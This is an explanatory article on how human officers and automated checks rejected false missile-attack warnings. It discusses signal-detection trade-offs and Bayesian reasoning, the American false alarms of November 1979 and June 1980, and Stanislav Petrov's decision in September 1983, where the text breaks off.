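# Human and automated judgment in rejecting false military alarms

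## What is a false alarm, and how is one judged?

A false military alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of satellites and radars to detect missiles in flight, since an intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less. Those networks have repeatedly shown attacks that did not exist. The best-known cases are the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the Soviet alarm of September 1983 and the Russian one of January 1995. No one took an irreversible step in any of these cases, but in other incidents people believed a false signal and fired.

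Software also rejects signals as false, a great many of them before anyone sees them. Comparing automated and human judgment requires knowing something about how a signal travels and how to calculate the probability that it is real.

### The warning chain

The warning chain is the path from a sensor, through computers and displays, to the people who assess a signal and can act on it. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) divided the American chain into sensors, computer centres with their communication links, and command posts.

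Satellites give the earliest sign of a launch by detecting the strong infrared light from a rocket motor's hot exhaust. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe how the American satellites work. Each one spins once every 10 seconds and sweeps a line of roughly 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the earth, recording the light from squares about a kilometre wide. Digital filtering on board removes the slowly varying background. The satellite then transmits only what exceeds a preset threshold, about half a percent of the data it collects. A further comparison removes bright spots that are still in the same square 10 seconds later, because a real missile will usually have moved.

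Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, as a solid object rather than a source of heat. Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors using different physics should both report an attack before anyone believes it. Hart and Goldwater treated this rule as fundamental to the design. It provides corroboration, meaning agreement from a second source that would not share the first one's error. Sunlit cloud, for example, may be bright in the infrared, but it does not return the radar echo of an object climbing at missile speed.

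The data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for defence against air and missile attack, whose computers analyse them and send the results to three other command posts. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also send data directly to all four posts. A duty officer can therefore compare NORAD's processed message with the data coming directly from the sensors, which is one way doubt about a warning can arise. If the data are ambiguous, staff at the posts confer, and if the threat persists, more senior people join them, up to the President.

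The Soviet chain had more links. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a computer algorithm turned the satellite data into an assessment, which the duty officer at the satellite command centre could check against the visual picture. His report went to the command post of the early-warning army, then the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff, which could begin the procedure for a nuclear response. Some alarms apparently went up the whole chain automatically, before anyone had assessed them.

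Even the people who receive an order may doubt it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. By Podvig's account, one obeyed and the rest recognised the order as a mistake.

### Three sources of false alarms

Equipment faults arise inside the chain, with no outside event behind them. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications device might send out false information two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. That month, a failed chip put the digit 2 into message fields that should have shown zero missiles. Test data that leak into the live system belong in the same category, because no sensor has detected anything. Podvig writes that in January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode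 for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The simulated attack, from China, reached the General Staff as an alarm, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

In a misread event, something gives off infrared light or returns a radar echo, but the computer or the officer misidentifies it. Forden and colleagues tentatively attribute the 1983 alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The 1995 alarm came from a research rocket whose flight resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile.

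The remaining source is deceivers, who plant a signal or make a real event look like something else. No deceiver was behind the well-known alarms of 1979 to 1995, but the possibility worried the American command. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, on NORAD's fear that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor outage. In a crisis, NORAD would have counted such an outage as a positive indication of attack. A trigger is a signal that starts a military response if people believe it, and a provocateur is an actor who stages a false trigger so that somebody else will respond. In a crisis, a provocateur could therefore have supplied part of the evidence of an attack by disabling a radar, without having to imitate a missile.

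The source of a false alarm determines which check is likely to help. A faulty processor's output will not match the data from the sensors that feed it, so looking at the sensor data exposes the fault. A glint from a cloud may trigger one infrared satellite, but it will probably not trigger a second one viewing from another angle, and it will not trigger a radar. A deceiver can study the checks in advance and shape the signal to pass them.

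### False alarms and misses

The opposite error is a miss, in which people dismiss or fail to detect a real attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) use Pearl Harbor as their example in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. They argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before the attack carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misinterpreted.

A warning system could avoid all false alarms by never sounding, or all misses by sounding continuously. Between these extremes, reducing one error increases the other. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains why for yes-or-no judgments in many fields. Suppose that each case yields some amount of evidence, such as the brightness of a spot in the infrared. Real attacks tend to give higher values than harmless events, but the two ranges overlap, so someone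 has to pick a cut-off. Lowering it catches more of the faint attacks but also causes more false alarms from bright harmless events, and raising it does the reverse.

Their illustrative figures for breast cancer screening show the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. If doctors act on a 5% probability of cancer, they detect 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act on 2%, they detect 95 and wrongly flag 50. Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible cut-off produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the curve to post-war research on radar. Changing the cut-off moves a system along its curve, while raising the curve requires better evidence, from a sharper sensor or an additional independent one.

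Early-warning satellites involve such a trade-off. Forden and colleagues explain that the satellites detect infrared light at wavelengths absorbed by water vapour and carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere. This absorption prevents false alarms by blocking most reflected sunlight, but it also hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. For most intercontinental missiles, this shortens the warning time of 25 or 30 minutes by about one minute. Hart and Goldwater reported a continuing problem in balancing the risk of missing a launch against the risk of burdening the system with irrelevant data.

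### How much to believe an alarm

A highly accurate alarm can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds, because real attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds of attack = prior odds of attack × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack, as judged before the alarm sounds. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the alarm sounds during an attack divided by the probability that it sounds when there is none. The posterior odds are the odds that a reasonable person should give to an attack after hearing the alarm.

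As a hypothetical example, suppose that time is divided into short intervals, and that an alarm catches 99% of attacks and sounds falsely in 1 of every 10,000 quiet intervals. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900.

| Prior probability of attack in the interval | Probability of attack once the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |
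| 1 in 1,000 | about 91% |

In the top row, ten million intervals would contain, on average, one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so an officer who hears the alarm is almost certainly hearing a false one. The equipment is the same in every row. Two officers could agree completely about the sensors and still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks war is unlikely and the other has been expecting it for weeks.

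The false-alarm rate matters just as much, and operators may not know what it is. If the alarm in the bottom row sounded falsely in 1 of every 100 intervals instead of 1 in 10,000, the probability of attack would drop from 91% to about 9%. Podvig finds that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and read ambiguous signals accordingly, which in Bayesian terms means they assumed a low likelihood ratio.

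Nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack the way an engineer measures a sensor's performance. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which covers the American command system, concedes that the evidence may be too small to yield more than fuzzy figures. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* draws on statistics of deaths in past wars, but a long-run record is of limited use on a particular night, because the risk then depends on the state of relations between two governments.

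In practice the prior came from intelligence and was rather crude. Barrett and colleagues compare American strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior, and they quote Blair's account of how NORAD used it. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair saw a danger that heightened tension and a false alarm from a single sensor could together convince NORAD that an attack was under way. A rise in tension should raise the prior, but somebody has to estimate by how much, and a fixed two-out-of-three rule omits that estimate.

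An officer can also count a crisis expectation, meaning a raised belief that an attack is coming, twice without noticing. The officer starts from a higher prior because of the crisis, and then takes a vague smudge on the display for a missile for the same reason. Swets and colleagues warn, about diagnosis in general, that including the same information twice doubles its influence and distorts the estimate.

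### The threshold for acting

A probability does not settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability of attack after the alarm, *F* the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

This is a simple case of a result that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived for signal detection in 1954. Swets and colleagues give the fuller version, which includes the benefits of correct decisions.

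The threshold depends on the action, so the same alarm can justify one step and rule out another. Starting bombers' engines on the ground because of a false alarm wastes some fuel and sleep, while a miss could mean losing the aircraft. If the miss is 10,000 times worse, again an illustrative figure, the threshold is about 0.01%, and even the 0.1% alarm in the top row of the table exceeds it. Firing missiles because of a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If that is only as bad as a miss, the threshold is 50%. If it is 100 times worse, the threshold is 99%, and the 91% alarm in the bottom row is below it.

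American and Soviet procedures both included steps short of launch. In June 1980 the Strategic Air Command sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines, which Hart and Goldwater called a prudent step, given how few minutes the bombers would have to escape. The comparable Soviet step was the preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself a launch order. Podvig judges that the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high". The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

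How bad a miss would be depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. A state that fears losing most of its missiles on the ground may adopt launch on warning, a posture in which it may fire on sensor reports before any warhead has landed. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which it was assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that believes this risks less by waiting, so it can keep its threshold for firing high.

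Blum and Paté-Cornell's model also includes the option of waiting for more evidence. In each period, an analyst decides whether to issue one of several graded alerts or wait for another signal, knowing that each planned response needs a certain lead time. Reversible steps help because they protect forces while the evidence comes in. But the other side may mistake them for preparations to attack, and a provocateur can trigger them more easily if the threshold is low.

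### Human judgment and coded plausibility checks

In a coded plausibility check, software rejects any signal that fails to meet conditions engineers set in advance. The brightness threshold and the 10-second comparison on the American satellites are examples. Such a check gives the same result at any hour, but it can use only the facts its designers thought to include, whereas a person can draw on anything they know. In Podvig's account, Soviet operators weighed the wider political context and the trustworthiness of the information they had.

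Swets and colleagues report that statistical rules have repeatedly proved more accurate than unaided experts in psychiatry and clinical psychology, and that researchers still dispute whether letting experts adjust the rule helps or hurts. They also retell a stock example from psychology in which the clinician knows something that a fixed rule leaves out. The rule puts the probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tomorrow at 0.84, but the clinician has just learned that the professor has broken his leg.

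In one mammography study, radiologists and a diagnostic rule did better together than either did alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, general radiologists scored 0.81 alone, the rule scored 0.85 using their ratings of the images, and radiologists who saw the rule's estimate scored 0.87. The rule came from 100 cases whose true diagnosis was known, half of them malignant. Missile warning has no such collection of real attacks from which to build a rule.

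Most real warning systems use both software and human checks, usually with the software first. The two can also overlap, as when a person carries out a fixed test. Before June 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before doing so.

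Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the human part of the system correctly evaluated errors produced by the electronic part. Their conclusion is fair for those two days but is a poor basis for ranking people above software in general. Officers at the command posts see only the signals that earlier filters let through, and their successes become known because an alarm has already sounded. No alarm sounds when a satellite's filter correctly discards a reflection. Forden and colleagues point out that American satellites also discard the detailed record of the background when they process data in space. The software's correct rejections therefore leave little trace to count.

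## How were the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 caught?

In each of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers at several command posts compared what they could see and concluded that no attack was happening. They conferred in formal telephone conferences that linked NORAD with the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, an alternate centre in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

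### The three levels of conference

The missile display conference was the lowest level and involved only the duty officers. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences (1,544 in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980), or nearly seven a day. Officers held these over harmless detections and when technicians had moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce unusual data. Another 147 (78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980) dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. NORAD's commander ended a display conference by judging whether the data showed a threat.

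If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order early measures to help forces survive an attack. Four of these conferences took place in the eighteen months. The highest level, the missile attack conference, would have included the President, and no one had ever convened one.

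Two of the four threat assessments concerned real objects in flight. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launch. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the threat assessment call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had indicated, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. He wrote that, strictly, the Pentagon duty officer should have started a different call that included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The officers considered doing so but held the threat assessment instead. The experience made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", as quoted in the National Security Archive's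 *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The other real event was a Soviet training exercise in March 1980, in which four submarine-launched missiles flew from the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that launches there were not unusual, but the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

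The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 occurred even though the sensors had detected nothing, unlike the two cases discussed above, in which officers had to work out what a sensor had detected.

### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls this a distortion and says that software simulating an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output somehow crossed into the regular warning display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and four months later its commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

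The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive's 2020 revision of its collection. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the pattern was that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Somebody had written the scenario to resemble an attack, so officers could hardly reject the display for looking random.

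The same picture appeared simultaneously at SAC and in the Pentagon. NORAD's computers had supplied the screens at all three command posts, so their agreement did not corroborate the warning. This was a common cause, meaning one fault that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together.

The direct lines from the sensors helped expose the false alarm. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski a memorandum from Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explaining the alarm to President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the attack as spurious and properly began the procedures for a mass raid, while the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, however, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon had noticed signs that the attack could not be real. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites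 showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on the way. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the threat was false.

By then, ten fighters had already taken off. So had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, though neither the President nor the Secretary of Defense was aboard.

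Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. But the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews at the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the orders, which supports his account, but he was also defending his own department and ended the memorandum with points for reassuring Congress, the press and allies.

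NORAD's officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. They had also asked for a separate computer for running tests, but were refused for lack of funds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that test data caused trouble again the following March, when a simulated target at a radar not yet in service was mistaken for a real one.

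### The disputed 3 a.m. call

Robert Gates, who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later directed the CIA, told a much more alarming story in his 1996 memoir. In his version, which he said came from Brzezinski, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call came from Odom, who now reported that no other warning system had detected a launch. Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes.

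The date of this call and the accuracy of Gates's account are uncertain. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The Archive's 2020 revision highlights Odom's remark about the 3 June conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The remark shows that Odom was on the line that night, but not that he woke Brzezinski.

Some details of the story match the November alarm and others match the June one. The story involves exercise data, which caused the November alarm, but a count that jumps from about 200 to more than 2,000 in the small hours resembles the June one. Three telephone calls with waits between them would also be hard to fit into the six minutes of the November alarm, whereas the false data in June came and went for half an hour. Gates was reporting someone else's recollection many years afterwards, and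 the story may combine two or more nights, so it is weak evidence of how close a senior official came to believing a false alarm.

### 3 June 1980

The June alarms began further along the warning chain. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a test message to show that the lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip that put 2s in place of zeros was in the equipment that prepared this message. NORAD's own screens received their information by another route, so they never showed the false missiles. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending out, so when the other posts called, its officers could not see what the callers saw.

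The fault had already appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the one in Maryland showed 9,000. These figures lasted about six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. Brown reported this to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which also gives timings for 3 June. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) gives NORAD's own chronology. Together with Hart and Goldwater's account, these documents give roughly the following sequence, in Eastern time. The senators put the first false attack at about 2:26, and NORAD puts it a minute earlier.

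| Time (a.m.) | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 | Pentagon: missiles classed as no threat, for a few seconds | Took no action |
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC: display cleared | NORAD reported all clear; SAC had the engines shut down but kept the crews aboard |
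| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, all shown as having already landed | The Pentagon duty officer convened a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference |
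| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

SAC crews started their engines under a rule that deliberately applied to every missile warning, plausible or not, so the engine start does not show that anyone at SAC believed the display. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter that SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times in the 1950s and 1960s. Better warning had since allowed SAC to keep them on the ground, on the condition that crews reacted to any missile warning, however unlikely it might turn out to be.

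The threat assessment conference is harder to explain, because by 2:49 NORAD had already denied the attack three times, the first time within moments of the first display. The Pentagon's screen had shown 220 missiles as landed, but there had been no explosions. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts were already sure the data were wrong. They accepted the explanation that the duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make certain everyone knew there was no threat.

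But the threat assessment conference also led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which stayed up for several hours. According to the senators, it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, but NORAD's chronology puts the take-off a few minutes before the formal denial. The fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated adds that the President's airborne command post had taxied into position for an emergency take-off. By then the submarine-launched missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's consoles, and the senior watch officer ordered the President's aircraft to hold.

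### 6 June 1980

To find the fault, NORAD put its computers back in their 3 June configuration and waited for the error to recur, which it did on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. NORAD had changed its software to intercept such an error, but the change failed to stop this one.

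SAC sent its crews to start engines again. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD replied almost immediately that it had no confidence in the data. The conference ended four minutes after the alarm began. False indications continued for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert three minutes after they stopped.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, listed this incident as a fifth threat assessment conference in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), apparently by mistake. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, describes the incident as contained below that level, which agrees with NORAD's chronology and the senators' list.

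The officers handled the second alarm better than the first in one respect. They settled it in a display conference, and no airborne command post took off. But SAC reacted as it had before. Its crews ran to their aircraft because of a display that had been wrong three days earlier, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. Experience had changed what people believed about the display, but they were still under instructions to react to any warning.

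### How the operators knew

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that they had rejected the data for three reasons. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the displays did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The absence of any sensor detection was the most useful of these, and the only one that clearly worked in November 1979 as well. According to the Department of Defense, sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers knew from the start that each of the 1980 warnings was probably false. But officers at SAC could not check everything this way, because the radars that watched for intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles as detected by those radars, its officers could look for the launches in the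 satellite data but had to ask NORAD for the radar data.

Judging whether a sequence makes sense requires some idea of what an attack would look like. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes an earlier case, in which a computer mistake in a radar system led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom wrote that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, and missiles that reached its field of view should already have passed several other sensors. In June 1980 the counts jumped from 2 to 200 and then vanished, which is equally hard to reconcile with missiles in flight.

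The weakness of this reasoning is that the first hours of a real war may not follow the expected pattern either. It would also have helped little with the data of November 1979, which came from a prepared attack scenario.

The disagreement between displays showed that at least some of them were wrong, but not that all of them were. The displays disagreed because the chip wrote 2s into random fields for random command posts. If it had instead sent every post an identical 200, officers could not have cited disagreement as a reason to reject the warning, just as they could not in November. Random 2s do not easily account for the 9,000 of 28 May or the 6 of 6 June, and Brown later told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again under test. The officers dismissed the data within minutes, without needing a correct diagnosis of the fault, which investigators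 took days to trace to one minicomputer and then to a suspect chip.

### Did judgment or procedure prevail?

Hart and Goldwater credited the human part of the system with catching the errors. They said that trained people assessed the data at every step and that only those people could direct a response. They did not think the country had been close to unleashing nuclear war. Brown had reached a similar conclusion about November 1979, praising a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

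Podvig considers the senators' explanation of the June 1980 threat assessment conference far too generous. If everyone already thought the data were wrong, he sees no good reason for that conference, or even for the display conferences on either day. None of the official reports addressed why the officers had not ended the first incident much sooner. He thinks the checklist overrode the officers' judgment too easily. It had no entry for an officer who simply did not trust the display, and the officers apparently did not feel able to add one. He attributes this to an assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, which shaped both the procedures and the judgment of the people who followed them.

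The timings support Podvig's objection to the threat assessment conference. The Pentagon raised the level of alarm nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false, and an aircraft took off as a result. His objection to the display conferences is weaker. Four posts normally used these conferences to compare their screens, and on 6 June they reached agreement this way in two minutes.

The evidence supports the senators' view that the false alarm did not bring the country close to war. No one convened a missile attack conference, and a bomber with its engines running still needed separate orders from senior leaders before it could attack. The officers recognised the false alarm within minutes, but they still did not control everything it had started. Counting 3 June as a success because people correctly disbelieved the alarm would leave out this second problem.

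Hart and Goldwater also had doubts about procedure, but their worry was missing a real attack. They noticed an air of confusion after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. They thought checklists would be essential under that kind of pressure but could not cover every scenario, and they were not sure that training gave controllers the right balance between checklist and judgment. Brown was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. An extra checklist entry for distrusting the display would have helped on 3 June, but it would increase the risk of ignoring a real alarm unless it also required the officer to look at the sensors.

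The officers were also somewhat lucky in the timing. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have been more nervous, and might have launched bombers or worse, if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Missile tests would have removed the officers' best reason for doubt, which was that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. If the chip had failed on the night in March 1980 when Soviet missiles flew from the Kurils, the officers would have had to decide whether four real missiles and 200 false ones were part of the same attack.

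Odom thought better equipment would not be enough. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written in the days after the second June alarm, he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having to do so within the five or ten minutes NORAD could provide.

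## What did Stanislav Petrov decide in 1983?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, but he had less evidence than the American officers of 1979 and 1980. They could see that their sensors had detected nothing, whereas Petrov's satellite had almost certainly detected real infrared light.

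### How the satellites watched for missiles

The Soviet satellites, called Oko ("eye"), watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that their sensors could pick out a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the surface of the earth. The satellites therefore flew in long, narrow orbits that took each one, once a day, to a high point about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there the missile fields lay near the edge of the earth's disc, so a missile that had climbed out of the lower atmosphere would appear against space.

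The grazing angle was also meant to prevent false alarms. Sunlight reflected from cloud or snow near the edge of Earth's disc normally passes through a lot of air before reaching the satellite, and the air absorbs most of it at the wavelengths the sensors probably used. American satellites also rely on this absorption, but the light reaching them passes through less air.

The satellites sent their images almost unprocessed to Serpukhov-15, a closed site about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow, where a computer searched them for launches. Each satellite also had several smaller telescopes, which Podvig thinks probably gave the operators a supplementary wide view of the earth in infrared and visible light.

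### The probable cause

Forden, Podvig and Postol worked out that when the alarm sounded that night, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was just reaching the highest point of its orbit. A straight line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have pointed at the sun at that moment.

Forden and colleagues then guess that there were scattered clouds high above the base, with little air above them to absorb reflected light. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected like mirrors, sending many times more light towards the sensor. As different clouds began to reflect, the computer counted more launches. If this is correct, the viewing angle that the designers chose to suppress reflections produced an exceptionally strong one.

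Orbital calculations give the alignment, but the clouds are an assumption. A high-level official commission reportedly concluded that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which is at least compatible with this explanation. Forden adds in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service, in which case its engineers would have had no earlier example to learn from.

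The London think tank Chatham House writes in a case study of the alarm that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched. This does not fit the reconstruction in which a reflection caused the alarm, because a satellite elsewhere in its orbit would be unlikely to catch the same reflection. Either the detail is wrong or the reconstruction is incomplete.

### What Petrov saw and what he could check

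A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), Petrov recalled about 15 seconds of shock. In an Associated Press interview, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said his team was close to panic and looking at him. A minute later the siren went off again for a second missile, and then for a third, fourth and fifth. The alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike", and the system rated its reliability as "highest".

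Petrov decided in less than five minutes, with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. In that time there were few things he could check:

- The crew tested the equipment and the software and found no fault.
- The operators who watched the visual picture saw no missiles. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he described them as only a support service and said that the protocol required him to decide from the computer's readout. Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check, which would make an empty picture weak evidence.
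- The ground radars reported to a different command centre and could not see over the horizon.

Accounts also differ on what he then did. The BBC writes that he decided not to report the launches, in breach of his instructions, but the same article says he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Podvig also writes that he reported to his superiors. According to The Washington Post, an alert about a single launch would not usually have gone straight to the General Staff, but this rapid series had already sent one there automatically. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, and his contribution was to tell them it was false.

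### The first reason: only five missiles

Petrov told The Washington Post that a country would not start a war with only five missiles, because they could do little damage. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive and intended to overwhelm Soviet defences all at once. According to Chatham House, he also did not expect an attack to come from only one base.

Software could easily have applied this test. Chatham House accepts that programmers could build the number of missiles into a warning algorithm, and the Soviet system already graded its alarms as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. But each extra detection made the system's alert more serious, whereas Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed five missiles rather than the hundreds he would have expected.

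The test also made sense given the consequences of a mistake. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, writes that the Soviet system was designed to detect a massive attack and could not deal with a small one. The military apparently believed that enough of its forces would survive a small attack to retaliate. Dismissing five real missiles would have been a disaster for the people they hit, but it would not have disarmed the country.

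A minimum count would not screen out a large false alarm. Forden warns that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake. The 1,400 missiles on the American screens in 1979 would have exceeded any such minimum. Petrov also saw the count rise and had to judge that it would not keep rising. An attacker who knew about the rule could keep an opening strike below the minimum.

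Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year. This judgment of prior probability agreed with Soviet doctrine, which expected a crisis of hours or days before any nuclear war. But other parts of the Soviet state were more worried. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month after mistaking it for a spy plane, and an intelligence programme called Operation RYaN was collecting signs of an American first strike. Chatham House describes the programme's reports as often inflated. Software can include a prior probability, but someone has to supply it. In September 1983, one based on those reports would probably have made the false alarm more believable.

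### The second reason: a new and flawed system

Petrov called the system "raw" and said the authorities had rushed it into service. They had formally accepted it only in December 1982. Podvig's history supports Petrov's opinion. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground. These charges destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before engineers removed them from the design in 1983. The software also had problems, before and after the system went on duty.

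Petrov knew the software from his own work. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs. He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at the command centre to keep up with the system. Chatham House adds that he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks, and that he was on duty that night only because a colleague was sick.

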